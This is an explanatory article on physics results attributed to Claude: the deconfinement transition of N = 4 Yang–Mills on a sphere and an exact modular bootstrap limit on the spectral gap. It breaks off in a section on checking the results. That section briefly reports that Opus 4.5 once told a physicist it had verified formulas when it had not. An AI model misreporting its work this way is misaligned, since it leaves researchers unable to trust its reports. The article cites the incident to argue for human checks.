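In a 2003 study, Ofer Aharony, Joseph Marsano, Shiraz Minwalla, Kyriakos Papadodimas and Mark Van Raamsdonk showed that the sign of the quartic coefficient b determines the order of the transition. They also suggested that deconfinement may generally be the boundary description of a black hole forming in a string theory.

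EconoTimes reported Claude's value, b = −1.48 × 10⁻³ λ², without naming the gauge theory, but it is almost certainly the N = 4 theory. The 2003 group had already dealt with pure Yang–Mills theory by 2005 and planned to do the same for N = 4. Reed also described the new result as the counterpart of Hawking and Page's, which fits N = 4 because its gravitational dual is the best understood. The numbers below are for N = 4.

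### The Polyakov loop

To tell the two phases apart, physicists imagine adding one very heavy charged particle to the hot system. At a fixed temperature T, time closes into a circle of length 1/T. When the particle goes once round this circle, the gluon field rotates its N possible charges, or colours, into one another. An N × N matrix U describes the rotation, and the Polyakov loop is the average of the entries on its diagonal:

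u₁ = (1/N) tr U.

The size of u₁ depends on how much the extra particle raises the free energy. In the cold phase, charges appear only in combinations that cancel, so adding a single charge raises the free energy by an infinite amount and u₁ is zero. In the hot phase, the increase is finite and u₁ is not zero.

The matrix U has N eigenvalues, which are points on a circle of radius 1, and u₁ is their average position. It is 0 when the points are spread evenly round the circle and has magnitude 1 when they are all at the same place. The transition is a change from evenly spread points to bunched ones. Similar averages, u₂, u₃ and so on, come from higher powers of U. For example, u₂ is large when the points gather in two clumps on opposite sides of the circle.

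The Polyakov loop also has a meaning on the gravity side, derived in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. The heavy particle is the end of a string that hangs down into the space, and as the particle goes round the time circle, the string sweeps out a surface. If there is a black hole, the time circle shrinks to a point at its horizon, so the surface can close off there and form a disc. The value of the loop depends on the disc's area, which is finite after subtracting the particle's own infinite mass, so the loop is not zero. If the space contains only gas, the circle never shrinks and the disc cannot form.

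### The action at zero coupling

The next step is to average over everything in the theory except u₁. Each value of u₁ is then left with a weight e^(−S), and near the transition the exponent S, called the effective action, has the form

S = N² (m₁² |u₁|² + b |u₁|⁴).

The most likely value of u₁ is the one with the lowest S, and the factor of N² makes it overwhelmingly likely as N grows. Only even powers of |u₁| appear in S, because all the fields of the theory are N × N matrices and turning every eigenvalue of U by the same angle has no effect on them. S can therefore depend on how tightly the eigenvalues are bunched, but not on where they are bunched. Although it is written as a square, m₁² can be negative.

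This formula holds only up to |u₁| = ½. If u₁ is the only nonzero average, the density of eigenvalues at angle θ is proportional to 1 + 2|u₁| cos θ. Above ½, that expression would be negative near θ = π, which is impossible for a density. Instead, a gap with no eigenvalues opens there, and S begins to rise steeply.

With no interaction, m₁² is simple enough to calculate by hand:

m₁² = 1 − z.

The 1 comes from the matrices themselves. Far more unitary matrices have evenly spread eigenvalues than bunched ones, so bunching has a cost. The quantity z comes from the hot particles, which favour bunching. It is the sum of e^(−E/T) over all the states that one particle can occupy on the sphere. For the N = 4 theory on a sphere of radius R,

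z = (6x + 16x^(3/2) + 12x² − 2x³) / (1 − x)³, where x = e^(−1/(RT)).

The 6x term comes from the lowest state of each of the theory's six scalar fields, and the 16x^(3/2) term comes from the lowest set of fermion states. The gluons' lowest states have more energy, so they first contribute at x².

As the temperature rises, z increases, reaching 1 when x = 7 − 4√3, or about 0.072. This corresponds to a temperature of 0.380/R, called the Hagedorn temperature, T_H. The number of states in the cold phase grows exponentially with energy, and at T_H the factor e^(−E/T) no longer falls fast enough with energy to outweigh that growth. Above T_H, m₁² is negative and the cold phase is unstable.

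At zero coupling, b is exactly zero, so at T_H both terms of S vanish and every value of |u₁| from 0 to ½ gives the same S. The transition is still first-order, strictly speaking, because the preferred value jumps from 0 to ½ at a single temperature, but no barrier separates the two values.

### What the sign of b decides

If b is positive, the cold phase survives right up to T_H. Above it, m₁² is negative and S is lowest at

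|u₁|² = −m₁² / 2b.

This value grows smoothly from zero at T_H. When m₁² falls to −b/2, |u₁| reaches ½, the gap opens in the eigenvalues, and a second continuous transition occurs.

One relative of the N = 4 theory does behave this way. *A second order deconfinement transition for large N 2+1 dimensional Yang-Mills theory* treated gluons on an ordinary two-dimensional sphere and found b = 0.00503 in its units. The eigenvalues begin to bunch at one temperature, and the gap opens at a slightly higher one. So nobody could assume that a gauge theory on a small sphere would have an abrupt transition.

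If b is negative, the change comes before the cold phase is unstable. While m₁² is still slightly positive, S rises as |u₁| moves away from zero, then turns over and falls. At |u₁| = ½ its value is

S = N² (m₁²/4 − |b|/16),

which drops below zero as soon as m₁² is less than |b|/4. At that point the system does better with bunched eigenvalues, even though spread-out ones are still stable against small disturbances. It jumps from |u₁| = 0 to a value just above ½. The gap is already open there, so no second transition remains.

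When λ is small, two terms of the series are enough even at a value of u₁ as large as ½, because each extra factor of |u₁|² comes with a further factor of λ². The sixth-power term is of order λ⁴, so it is much smaller than the b term at any allowed value of u₁.

### Why b first appears at three loops

Physicists calculate S by drawing diagrams of the particles' possible interactions. Each particle in the theory carries two colour labels, one for the row of its matrix and one for the column, so physicists draw its path as a double line. When N is large, the only diagrams that matter are those that can be drawn on a flat sheet without lines crossing, and these divide the sheet into regions. A diagram with one loop has two regions, counting the outside, and each extra loop adds another.

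Each region contributes one factor from the list u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, where u₀ is 1. The factor depends on how many times the region's edge winds round the time circle, and the windings of all the regions must add up to zero. A term in |u₁|⁴ needs four factors, two with winding +1 and two with winding −1, so it needs four regions, which means three loops.

| Loops | Power of λ | Regions | What it contributes near the transition |
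|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ⁰ | 2 | The costs of \|u₁\|² and \|u₂\|² |
| 2 | λ¹ | 3 | A correction to m₁², and a term that links u₂ to two factors of u₁ |
| 3 | λ² | 4 | A direct \|u₁\|⁴ term |

The two-loop term that links u₂ to u₁ also affects b. Once u₁ is not zero, this term pulls u₂ slightly away from zero, which lowers S. The shift in u₂ is proportional to λ|u₁|², and the saving is proportional to its square, so it has the same form as the three-loop term. Altogether,

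b = λ² (D − C² / m₂²),

where D is the direct three-loop coefficient, C is the strength of the two-loop link, and m₂² is the cost of u₂. At the Hagedorn temperature of the N = 4 theory, the formula for free particles gives an m₂² of about 0.49, so u₂ is still firmly held near zero when u₁ has become free to move.

The second part of b can only push the transition towards being abrupt, because C² and m₂² are both positive. The direct part, D, can have either sign. In the two-dimensional example, D must be positive and large enough to outweigh the second part. The much easier two-loop work is therefore not enough to tell the sign of b for the N = 4 theory, unless D also happens to be negative.

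### What the derivation has to include

The press accounts gave the result of Claude's derivation but not its steps, and Reed pointed out that no one had yet explained why the 2003 calculation was so hard to complete. The general course of the work is still clear, because the 2003 framework defines b and two groups of physicists have completed similar calculations.

The calculation starts by sorting every field on the sphere into modes, the patterns in which it can vibrate. In units of 1/R, a scalar field in the N = 4 theory has 1 mode with energy 1, 4 with energy 2, 9 with energy 3, and so on. The lowest fermion modes have energy 3/2, and the lowest gluon modes have energy 2. One part of the gluon field has no vibrations of its own and acts as an instantaneous electric force between charges, so the diagrams need a separate kind of line for it.

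*A second order deconfinement transition for large N 2+1 dimensional Yang-Mills theory* labels its three-loop diagrams for gluons alone on the two-dimensional sphere with letters, which run at least as far as the fourteenth, in "3n". The N = 4 theory needs all of the corresponding diagrams, plus versions in which scalars or fermions replace some of the gluons. It also has interactions that a theory of gluons alone lacks, such as one between two fermions and a scalar.

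Each diagram becomes a sum over modes. A three-loop diagram in which lines always meet three at a time has four meeting points and six lines, so the sum runs over six mode numbers. Each meeting point contributes an integral over the sphere that measures how well three vibration patterns overlap. The overlap is zero unless the three mode numbers could be the sides of a triangle, which removes many combinations. The calculation also includes integrals over the times at which the particles meet. In the published diagram "3n", a single term contains four particle lines, two of them differentiated with respect to time, and two more factors for the electric force.

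Most terms in such a sum do not contribute to b. A line can wind around the time circle any number of times, and different windings give different combinations of u₁, u₂ and so on. The calculation keeps only the part proportional to two factors of tr U and two of its conjugate.

Some of the sums converge so quickly that a few energy levels are enough for good accuracy. A line that winds once around the time circle carries a factor of x raised to the power of its energy. At the transition, x is about 0.072, so each extra unit of energy makes the contribution about 14 times smaller. These lines represent the real particles of the hot gas, few of which have high energy at this temperature.

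Lines that do not wind have no such factor. A three-loop diagram gives four factors of u₁ and its conjugate if just two of its lines wind. The other lines then form a closed loop of virtual particles, which the two real particles exchange as they scatter. In three dimensions of space, the sum over this loop can grow without limit as higher modes are included, in proportion to the logarithm of the highest energy.

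The infinities cancel when all the diagrams are added together, but a computer can add only a finite number of modes, so the calculation has to cut off the sum somewhere. The obvious cutoff, dropping all modes above a fixed energy, breaks the theory's gauge symmetry, which relates different descriptions of the same gluon field. The infinities may still cancel, but they can leave a finite error. Because b is small, such an error could give it the wrong sign, and the sign is what the calculation has to determine.

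For this reason, the pure Yang–Mills calculation in *A first order deconfinement transition in large N Yang-Mills theory* needed a new method of handling divergences on a three-dimensional sphere. The two-dimensional case was easier because the relevant coefficients were finite. In 2006 physicists used the methods of the pure Yang–Mills calculation to find how weak interactions shift the transition temperature, and their result agreed with independent derivations. Anyone who took up the N = 4 problem, including Claude, could therefore start from a method that had passed a serious test.

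Supersymmetry helps by making the N = 4 theory finite overall, so λ does not change with the energy at which one measures it, and b is a number times λ². In pure Yang–Mills theory the coupling does change, so one has to state the scale. But supersymmetry also adds a complication, because the cancellation between fermions and the other fields depends on how the sums are cut off. If the fermion sum stops at a slightly different place from the scalar sum, a finite piece is left over and has to be identified and subtracted.

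The last step is to sum the direct diagrams to get D, calculate C from the two-loop diagrams with the same conventions, and combine D and C. A factor of 2 in the definition of one field would affect D and C² differently, so an error in conventions could change the sign of b as well as its size.

The calculation most likely stayed unfinished because it was so laborious. A physicist could spend a year on it and get only one number, whose sign many colleagues would have guessed correctly. If so, Claude finished it by doing the work. Claude may also have found a shortcut, perhaps in its second calculation, such as a way to organise the fields so that supersymmetry cancels whole groups of diagrams before the sums begin. A shortcut like that would interest specialists more than the number, because they could use it on other theories.

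### What the value of b means in practice

Converting the coefficient into a temperature requires knowing how the preprint defines λ and S. EconoTimes did not report the definitions, so the example below uses the usual ones, in which S has the form given above and λ is N times the square of the theory's basic coupling. A different convention could change the size of the temperature gaps below, but not their sign. For example, if the preprint's λ were half the usual one, the gaps would be a quarter as large.

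The transition happens when m₁² = |b|/4. With Claude's value, that is

m₁² = 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ λ².

The cold phase becomes unstable when m₁² = 0. To see how far apart these two points are in temperature, one can use the formula for z. Near the Hagedorn temperature it gives

m₁² ≈ 3.95 × (T_H − T) / T_H,

so the transition temperature is lower than T_H by a fraction of about 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ λ².

For λ = 0.1, the fraction is a little under one in a million. If the cold phase became unstable at exactly a million degrees, the system would switch to the hot phase less than one degree below that. The interaction also shifts T_H itself by a fraction λ/8π², or about 0.13%. That shift is more than a thousand times larger than the gap, so a calculation of the transition temperature to first order in λ could not have shown whether the transition was abrupt.

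The hot phase can also exist slightly below the transition temperature, just as water vapour can last for a while below its boiling point. It is possible there, though not preferred, as long as m₁² is less than |b|/2. The abrupt transition therefore sits in a narrow band of temperatures, of width proportional to λ², in which both phases are stable against small disturbances.

Although the band is narrow, the transition is strongly first-order when measured by its latent heat, the energy that the system absorbs when it switches. The latent heat depends on the size of the jump in u₁, which is about ½ however weak the interaction is. The same formulas give a latent heat of 3N²/8R, which does not vanish as λ goes to zero.

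The barrier between the phases does become tiny. At the transition, S has a hill of height N²|b|/64 between |u₁| = 0 and |u₁| = ½. If the hill is lower than about 1, random fluctuations carry the system back and forth over it and the phases are not clearly distinct. With Claude's b, the hill reaches a height of 1 when N is about 208/λ. For λ = 0.1, that means matrices with about 2,000 rows and columns. The transition is abrupt in the large-N limit, but a simulation of this theory with N = 10 at the same coupling would show a smooth change.

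### From weak to strong coupling

Repeating Hawking and Page's calculation for the five-dimensional spacetime that matches the N = 4 theory gives a similar set of temperatures at strong coupling. The radius of the boundary sphere, R, replaces the curvature scale L.

| | Weak coupling | Strong coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Hot phase first becomes possible | T_H × (1 − 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ λ²) | 0.450/R |
| System switches to the hot phase | T_H × (1 − 0.94 × 10⁻⁴ λ²) | 0.477/R |
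| Cold phase becomes unstable | T_H, close to 0.380/R | T_H, which grows as the fourth root of λ |
| Latent heat | 0.375 N²/R | 1.5 N²/R |

Events happen in the same order in both columns. Each column also has an unstable state between the first and last temperatures. At weak coupling this state is the top of the hill in S, and at strong coupling it is the small black hole, which cannot stay in balance with the gas. Because b is negative, all three states can continue from strong coupling to weak. If b had been positive, the weak-coupling theory would have had no such hill, and the small black hole would have had to disappear at some coupling in between.

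From small to large λ, the transition temperature rises by only about a quarter and the latent heat grows by only a factor of four. The Hagedorn temperature rises much more, from almost equal to the transition temperature when λ is small to far above it when λ is large.

For the transition to become continuous at intermediate coupling, the transition temperature would have to rise to meet the Hagedorn temperature, T_H, which is the same as b rising to zero. The two temperatures are equal at λ = 0. Claude's result shows that the transition temperature falls below T_H as soon as the interaction is switched on, and at large λ the two are far apart. They would therefore have to meet again at intermediate λ and then separate.

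Physicists already know one of the two curves well, the Hagedorn temperature T_H of the N = 4 theory. Quantum spectral curve methods, which use the theory's hidden symmetries, have given T_H in the large-N limit even at couplings where neither gravity nor a weak-coupling series is reliable. *Hagedorn temperature from holography* (2026) cites these results and extends string-theory predictions at strong coupling to systems that rotate or carry charge. In the string description, a field called the thermal scalar becomes massless as the temperature approaches T_H from below. This signals the same instability as m₁² reaching zero in the boundary theory.

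The transition temperature is harder to track because it depends on the hot phase as well as the cold one. It is the temperature at which the two phases have equal free energy, and it can't be determined from the point at which one of them becomes unstable. Starting from strong coupling, Landsteiner (1999) calculated the first string corrections to the black hole's free energy and to the critical temperature in *String Corrections to the Hawking-Page Phase Transition*. These corrections shrink as λ grows, so they work well close to the limit where Einstein's theory applies, but they lose accuracy as the size of the universe approaches one string length.

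The next step from weak coupling would be to calculate the λ³ term in b. If that term is large and positive, it could cancel the λ² term at some moderate coupling, though further terms might be just as large there. Claude's calculation fixes the sign of b only where λ is small enough for the λ² term to dominate, and a single coefficient is not enough to determine how small that is.

Pure Yang–Mills theory is an encouraging comparison. Its transition is first-order on a small sphere, where the coupling is weak, and computer simulations indicate that it is also first-order in infinite volume, where the coupling is strong. *A first order deconfinement transition in large N Yang-Mills theory* therefore conjectured that the transition is first-order on a sphere of any size. A similar conjecture now looks reasonable for N = 4 at every coupling. Simulations could test it in principle, but they replace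 spacetime with a grid, which breaks most of the theory's supersymmetry, and the barrier calculation above suggests that they would need impractically large matrices at weak coupling. Moderate coupling would be a better test, since the barrier should be higher there if the transition is still first-order.

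## The modular bootstrap problem and how Claude solved it

The modular bootstrap puts upper limits on the spectral gap, Δ₁, which is the distance from empty space to the first new state of a two-dimensional conformal field theory. Physicists have lowered the limit several times since 2009 with better arguments and more computation, but they did not know how low the method could take it. Anthropic credits Claude with finding exactly how low the simplest version of the method can take the limit.

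### The partition function on a torus

Each state of such a theory has a scaling dimension Δ and a spin. If the theory's one dimension of space is a circle of length 2π, the energy of a state is Δ − c/12, where the central charge c measures how many degrees of freedom the theory has. The vacuum has Δ = 0, so its energy is −c/12. On the gravity side, c equals 3L/2G, so a large c means a universe much bigger than the scale at which quantum gravity matters.

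States come in families. The lightest state in each family is called a primary, and the theory's symmetry generates the others, called its descendants. The vacuum's descendants correspond to ripples at the edge of an empty universe. Physicists learn nothing new from them because every theory has them, so Δ₁ refers to the lightest primary other than the vacuum.

At temperature 1/β the partition function is

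Z(β) = sum over all states of e^(−β(Δ − c/12)).

The torus has a space circle of length 2π and a time circle of length β. Swapping the two and rescaling the torus, so that the space circle again has length 2π, turns β into 4π²/β. The swap must leave the partition function unchanged, so

Z(β) = Z(4π²/β).

*Constraining the spectral gap of 2d CFTs just above c=1* (Benjamin, Langhoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out a second condition alongside the first. Cutting the torus open, twisting one end through a full turn and rejoining it must also change nothing, so every spin must be a whole number.

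The swap alone gives the entropy of a black hole. When the system is very cold, the vacuum contributes far more to Z than all other states, and Z is close to e^(βc/12). The swap means Z must be close to e^(π²c/3β) when the system is very hot, and only an enormous number of heavy states can add up to that. Calculating the number of states at energy E from this Z gives an entropy of 2π√(cE/3). This is the entropy of a BTZ black hole, named after Máximo Bañados, Claudio Teitelboim and Jorge Zanelli, which exists in a universe with two dimensions of space.

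The hot and cold expressions are equal at β = 2π, the one value that the swap leaves unchanged. The Hawking–Page transition in this smaller universe also happens there.

### Hellerman's argument at the self-dual temperature

The entropy formula gives the average density of the heavy states, but not where they start. In 2009 the physicist Simeon Hellerman found a way to limit where they start by examining β = 2π, the self-dual temperature.

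The partition function is symmetric about β = 2π when plotted against the logarithm of β. Because the curve is also smooth, its first and third derivatives are zero at that point. Each of these conditions gives an equation that the list of states must satisfy.

To see roughly what they imply, let x be 2π times the energy of a state. If c is large and only the highest power of x matters, the two equations require the sums of x e^(−x) and x³ e^(−x) over all states to be zero. The vacuum has x = −V, where V = πc/6, so it contributes −V e^V to the first sum and −V³ e^V to the second. The other states must therefore contribute V e^V and V³ e^V. If they all have positive energy, dividing the second total by the first gives V² as a weighted average of x² over these states. At least one of them must have x² no greater than this average, and so x no greater than V. Its energy is then at most c/12,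 which makes its Δ at most c/6.

The full argument keeps the lower powers and counts only primaries, and it gives

Δ₁ ≤ c/6 + 0.47, approximately.

A worked example with c = 25 shows where the extra piece comes from. Removing the descendants replaces c by c − 1 in the energy, so x becomes 2π(Δ − (c − 1)/12), which here is 2π(Δ − 2). It also multiplies the partition function by a factor of √β, which adds lower powers of x to the equations:

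1. The first derivative gives each primary the coefficient x − 1/2, and the third gives it x³ − 9x²/2 + 13x/4 − 1/8. Both coefficients are multiplied by e^(−x), and both sums over primaries must vanish.
2. The vacuum has x = −4π. It contributes −13.04 to the first sum and −2,734 to the second, in units of e^(4π). These figures include a small correction, because the vacuum has fewer descendants than other primaries.
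3. Subtracting 209.7 times the first equation from the second cancels the vacuum. Every other primary now has the coefficient x³ − 9x²/2 + 13x/4 − 1/8 − 209.7(x − 1/2).
4. This coefficient is positive whenever x is greater than 16.57. If every primary except the vacuum lay above that value, a sum of positive numbers would have to equal zero.

The vacuum alone does not satisfy the first equation, so there must be other primaries. At least one of them must then have x of 16.57 or less, which means Δ₁ is at most 2 + 16.57/(2π), or 4.64. The general formula gives the same number.

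The argument needs only the swap and the fact that no energy level can hold a negative number of states.

### Better limits, and why they were hard to find at large c

Hellerman used two derivatives, but the symmetry makes every odd derivative vanish, so there are infinitely many equations to combine. A linear functional is a recipe for combining them. To rule out a proposed gap, a physicist looks for a functional that gives the vacuum a positive value and gives no state above the gap a negative value. If one exists, the total cannot be zero as the equations require, so no theory has that gap.

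A computer can search for the coefficients that give the lowest bound using derivatives up to a fixed order N. *Modular Bootstrap Revisited* (2016) noted that the result is a rigorous bound for every N, but that the best possible bound is reached only as N goes to infinity. Benjamin and colleagues recalled that for central charges c from 1 to 4, the numerical results settle on c/6 + 1/3.

The search becomes much harder at large c, because the bound needs more derivatives to converge. At c = 1,200, for example, the vacuum's term at the self-dual temperature is about 10^273, and the computer has to balance it very precisely against other terms. *Bootstrapping the Spectral Function* (2017) reported that calculations had reached central charges of order 100. The bound's slope was still falling there. If, as conjectured, the slope keeps falling as c grows, it must end up below 1/9. Later numerical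 work extrapolated to a limit of about c/9.1.

*Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* (2019) also made progress, without computers, by connecting the bootstrap to an old question in geometry, how densely equal spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. The connection is exact for theories with an extra symmetry, written U(1)^c. In these theories, the spinless bootstrap, which ignores the spins of the states, is the same mathematical problem as a standard method for finding an upper limit on the density of sphere packings in 2c dimensions. Mathematicians had recently used that method to find the densest packings in 8 and 24 dimensions, which correspond to c = 4 and c = 12.

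The functionals that solve those two cases also work on ordinary two-dimensional theories, where they give exact bounds of 1 at c = 4 and 2 at c = 12. The same construction proves that every theory with c ≥ 12 has a non-vacuum primary with Δ ≤ c/8 + 1/2. At c = 25 this bound is 3.63, a full unit below Hellerman's. A refinement lowers the bound to about c/8.5 when c is very large.

The table compares these limits at c = 1,200. For the last three rows it uses only the leading term.

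| Limit on Δ₁ | Standing before November 2026 | Value at c = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| c/6 + 0.47 | Proved by Hellerman | 200.5 |
| c/8 + 1/2 | Proved for c of at least 12 | 150.5 |
| c/8.5 | Proved for very large c | 141 |
| c/9.1 | Extrapolated from numerical bounds | 132 |
| c/12 | Suggested by gravity | 100 |

### Why gravity suggests c/12

Pure gravity, meaning gravity without matter, is unusually simple in a universe with two dimensions of space. Gravitational waves cannot travel through the interior, so the theory has only black holes and ripples at the edge, which are descendants of the vacuum. The lightest black hole has zero energy in the classical theory, which corresponds to Δ = c/12. Black holes can have any energy above that, so a theory with a gravity description should have primaries from about c/12 upwards, whatever else it contains.

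For many years most specialists therefore expected the true limit on Δ₁ to approach c/12 at large c. Some numerical evidence supported this expectation. *The Geometry of the Modular Bootstrap* (2023) mapped the range of partition functions that the bootstrap allows and found that this range changes character at a critical gap between (c − 1)/12 and c/12. At large c, the sharp corners in the map, which sometimes mark real theories, appeared only below c/12.

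The gravity argument covers only two-dimensional theories with a gravity description, while the bootstrap covers every consistent two-dimensional theory. The physicist Eric Perlmutter examined this weakness in *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics*. Work over the past several years suggests that smooth spacetime in this setting describes averages over many theories. An average gives little information about the most unusual theories in it, and a theory with a lot of special structure might have no black holes of the usual kind.

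Perlmutter supported this with the Narain theories, which describe c free particles moving on a space shaped by a lattice. Physicists have proved that a typical Narain theory has a gap of about c/17.1 when c is large, and a calculation that resembles gravity gives the same value. But the best upper limit that applies to every Narain theory is much higher, about c/9.8. The gravity-like calculation therefore gives the correct gap for a typical theory but can't determine whether there are exceptions with larger gaps. There may be none, because an upper limit does not show that any theory reaches it.

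The same could be true of the theories in the main problem. If so, a gap larger than c/12 would be a fact about unusual theories and would not contradict anything known about black holes.

### What it means to find the exact limit

Before November, the best limit that the bootstrap could give at large c was known to be below c/8.5, with numerical evidence for a value near c/9.1. Benjamin and colleagues explained why it could not be lower than (c − 1)/12. The partition function of a single free particle on a circle, a theory with c = 1, obeys the swap. Its states can be relabelled as the states of a theory with a larger c, which makes its vacuum an ordinary state at Δ = (c − 1)/12. The relabelled theory has no vacuum, so it is not a real theory, but it satisfies the equations. Therefore, no functional can exclude a gap below that value.

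The "simplest version" of the technique is almost certainly the spinless bootstrap, which has one equation and one variable, the temperature. It ignores the requirement that spins be whole numbers, and it allows any non-negative number of states at each energy, including fractions. It exists both for ordinary theories and for those with U(1)^c symmetry. Claude's result is more likely to concern ordinary theories, because Anthropic presented it as a result about black holes and those are the theories that matter for gravity. If so, an exact answer should be close to c/9.1 at large c, because that value was extrapolated for the same version.

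The two-equation version that Hellerman used is a good small model of what Claude had to do, because it can be solved completely. At c = 25, the functional gives an upper limit of 4.64 on the gap, Δ₁. A list with only the vacuum and one energy level at exactly 4.64, holding about 3.7 trillion states, satisfies both equations. Any lower limit would exclude this list, so 4.64 is the exact limit the two equations give.

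Solving the full spinless problem takes the same two ingredients with infinitely many equations. The list needs infinitely many energy levels. The functional must be zero for the vacuum and at every other level, and it can never be negative above the gap, so at each level past the first it must touch zero and turn back up. *Sphere Packing and Quantum Gravity* uses a functional with zeros at (c + 4)/8 plus 0, 1, 2 and so on. At c = 4 and c = 12, this pattern matches a list that satisfies the equations, so the bound is exact. At other values of c, the levels are less evenly spaced and have no obvious formula.

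Exact solutions were rare even in cases that look easy. *Free partition functions and an averaged holographic duality* (2020) studied theories with U(1)^c symmetry and proved the exact bound for c = 1 with spin included. Numerical results strongly suggested equally simple answers for c = 2 with spin and c = 1 without it, but no technique known at the time could prove them. Claude was therefore working on a kind of problem where physicists could often compute the answer to many decimal places but could not derive it.

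The problem is somewhat easier at large c, because many details of the spectrum should stop mattering. The levels lie very close together compared with c, so a mathematician can treat them as a smooth density and look for a functional whose shape depends only on the ratio Δ/c. The infinite set of conditions then becomes a problem about continuous functions, whose answer is a single number, the slope of the limit. A natural way to find the slope is to solve for the density and the functional together, since each is determined by where the other vanishes.

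Claude could draw on a lot of earlier work. Hellerman had supplied the equation and the idea of combining its derivatives. Work on the connection to sphere packing had produced functionals that give exact results in special cases. Numerical studies had approximated the answer, but its exact value was still unknown. The press focused on the phase transition, and neither Reed nor EconoTimes reported the steps of the bootstrap derivation or any failed approaches.

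The earlier bounds were numerical. A computer search gives a valid limit but cannot rule out that a longer search would find a stronger one, and extrapolation estimates the endpoint without proving it. Claude's result is described as exact, which implies an analytic answer, with a formula or an equation that fixes the number. An exact result is not necessarily rigorously proven, because physicists also use the word when they derive a formula by treating a dense set of levels as continuous without bounding the error. A full proof would need to bound that error, or to provide a functional and a spectrum that give the same value.

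### How much the simplest version leaves out

An exact limit for the spinless bootstrap would be of little use if adding spin changed the answer greatly. *The Geometry of the Modular Bootstrap* found that requiring whole-number spins gave clearly stronger results at small c (c = 12), but at c = 100 it made very little difference to either the map of allowed partition functions or the limit on the gap.

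Including spin takes much more computation. For theories with U(1)^c symmetry, *Free partition functions and an averaged holographic duality* could not get useful limits with spin for c much above 15. Physicists can take the version without spin to larger c, where it seems to lose little. The evidence for this is numerical and comes from moderate values of c, so a small difference in the slope could still appear as c grows.

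The simplest version also leaves out the rule that the number of states at each energy must be a whole number. At c = 1.003, Benjamin and colleagues lowered the limit on the gap from 0.5005 to 0.041 by requiring a whole number of spin-1 states in a chosen range of energies. The limit changed much less at larger c, and above about c = 1.2 it stayed within a few hundredths of the old one. A plausible reason is that when a theory has few states, a solution can easily include half a state, which the rule forbids, but when a level holds trillions of states, rounding to a whole number hardly changes the sum.

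### What the result means for pure gravity

If the exact limit is near c/9.1, it is about a third higher than c/12, the energy at which black holes begin. The spinless bootstrap then cannot prove that the first new state must appear by that energy, however much computing power physicists use. They would have to add enough information about the theory to lower the limit to c/12.

Requiring whole-number spins and whole-number counts of states does not rule out gaps above c/12 either. Chang, Liu and Ma proved this in *Large gaps and BTZ entropy in modular spectra with positive integer degeneracies* (2026) by building partition functions that have such gaps and satisfy all the conditions on the torus. Each has a single vacuum, separate energy levels, whole-number spins and a positive whole number of states at every level. For every sufficiently large c, the gap can be (1 + κ)(c − 1)/12 for any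 positive κ below a fixed limit. They also checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

Their construction starts from an earlier attempt to calculate the partition function of pure gravity by adding up the contributions of all the relevant spacetimes. The sum obeys the swap, but it has two faults. Its energies form a continuous range instead of separate levels, and in some places the number of states is negative. Chang and colleagues repaired the sum one energy band at a time:

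1. They changed the states in one band to what they wanted, and added a correction at higher energies so that the whole still obeyed the swap.
2. They replaced the continuous range in the next band with a finite number of levels, each holding a whole number of states. They chose the levels to match many of the averages of the original range, which kept the corrections at higher energies small.
3. They moved up to the next band without disturbing the levels already in place, and proved that the process converges at every temperature.

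This result also applies to Claude's problem, because every partition function that passes the stricter tests also passes the spinless one. The spinless limit must therefore exceed c/12 by an amount proportional to c. Together with the earlier proof of c/8.5, this means the exact slope is above 1/12 and at most 1/8.5. The old expectation that the bootstrap would eventually reach c/12 is therefore wrong for any version that uses only the torus.

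These results do not show that a universe with such a large gap exists, because a partition function lists a theory's states but not how they interact. A complete theory also needs consistent probabilities for how its particles scatter, and consistent answers on surfaces with more holes than a torus. Chang and colleagues propose testing for both next. Many of their lists may fail, and the exact limit of the spinless bootstrap cannot show which ones.

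Some of the lists also look unlike ordinary gravity. In the family whose gap exceeds c/12 by an amount proportional to c, there are far more states just above the gap than the black hole entropy formula predicts, and the number of states agrees with the formula only at higher energies. Another family has a gap a fixed distance above (c − 1)/12. Its levels can be chosen so that, after slight smoothing, the number of states matches the black hole prediction to every order in 1/c. The match holds even at energies between 0 and c/12, where hot gas is the preferred state at the corresponding temperature. This second family is more promising for pure gravity because its black holes start at about the right energy and appear in the right numbers.

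Perlmutter reached c/12 differently, by adding an assumption about the black holes themselves. The energy levels of a chaotic quantum system follow the same statistics as the eigenvalues of a large random matrix, which are spaced more evenly than numbers placed at random. Black holes appear to be chaotic in this sense. Perlmutter assumed that the heavy states follow these statistics and that their contributions do not cancel to an extreme degree. The gap then exceeds (c − 1)/12 only by an amount that becomes negligible compared with c, with at most one exceptional value for each large c.

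That conclusion is consistent with the other results if theories with larger gaps have unusually regular or finely tuned spectra. Chang and colleagues found a continuous range of gaps above c/12 at the same c, but Perlmutter's theorem allows only one exception. Most of their large-gap lists therefore probably break one of Perlmutter's assumptions. The concentration of states just above the gaps in their lists makes this more plausible.

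Claude's limit applies to all these cases because the spinless bootstrap makes no assumption about chaos. For pure gravity, it is an upper bound on the energy of the lightest black hole, and a fairly loose one if the statistical picture is right. Physicists who want to prove that black holes start at c/12 now have good reason to stop refining the simplest method and work on interactions, surfaces with more holes or the statistics of heavy states.

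## How the results were checked

Physicists wanted the sign of b from the phase-transition calculation, and a single wrong factor could reverse it. EconoTimes reported two checks on the sign, both described in the preprint of 7 November. A physicist checked several cases whose answers were already known, and a second Claude calculation reached the same result by a different method. EconoTimes did not name the physicist or the cases, or describe the two methods.

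Reed wrote instead that Claude checked its own mathematics against known results. Both accounts may be right, since an agent would normally test its program before anyone else looked at it. But the physicist's check is more reliable, because a person who runs the comparison can see both numbers. Less than a year earlier, Opus 4.5 had told Schwartz that it had verified formulas when it had not.

### What the known cases could test

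A known-case check applies the same method to a problem whose answer is already known. If Claude wrote a program that calculates b for any set of fields on a sphere, a physicist can run it on a simpler theory and compare the output with a published value. A wrong factor in a formula that both theories use will usually make the result for the simpler theory wrong too.

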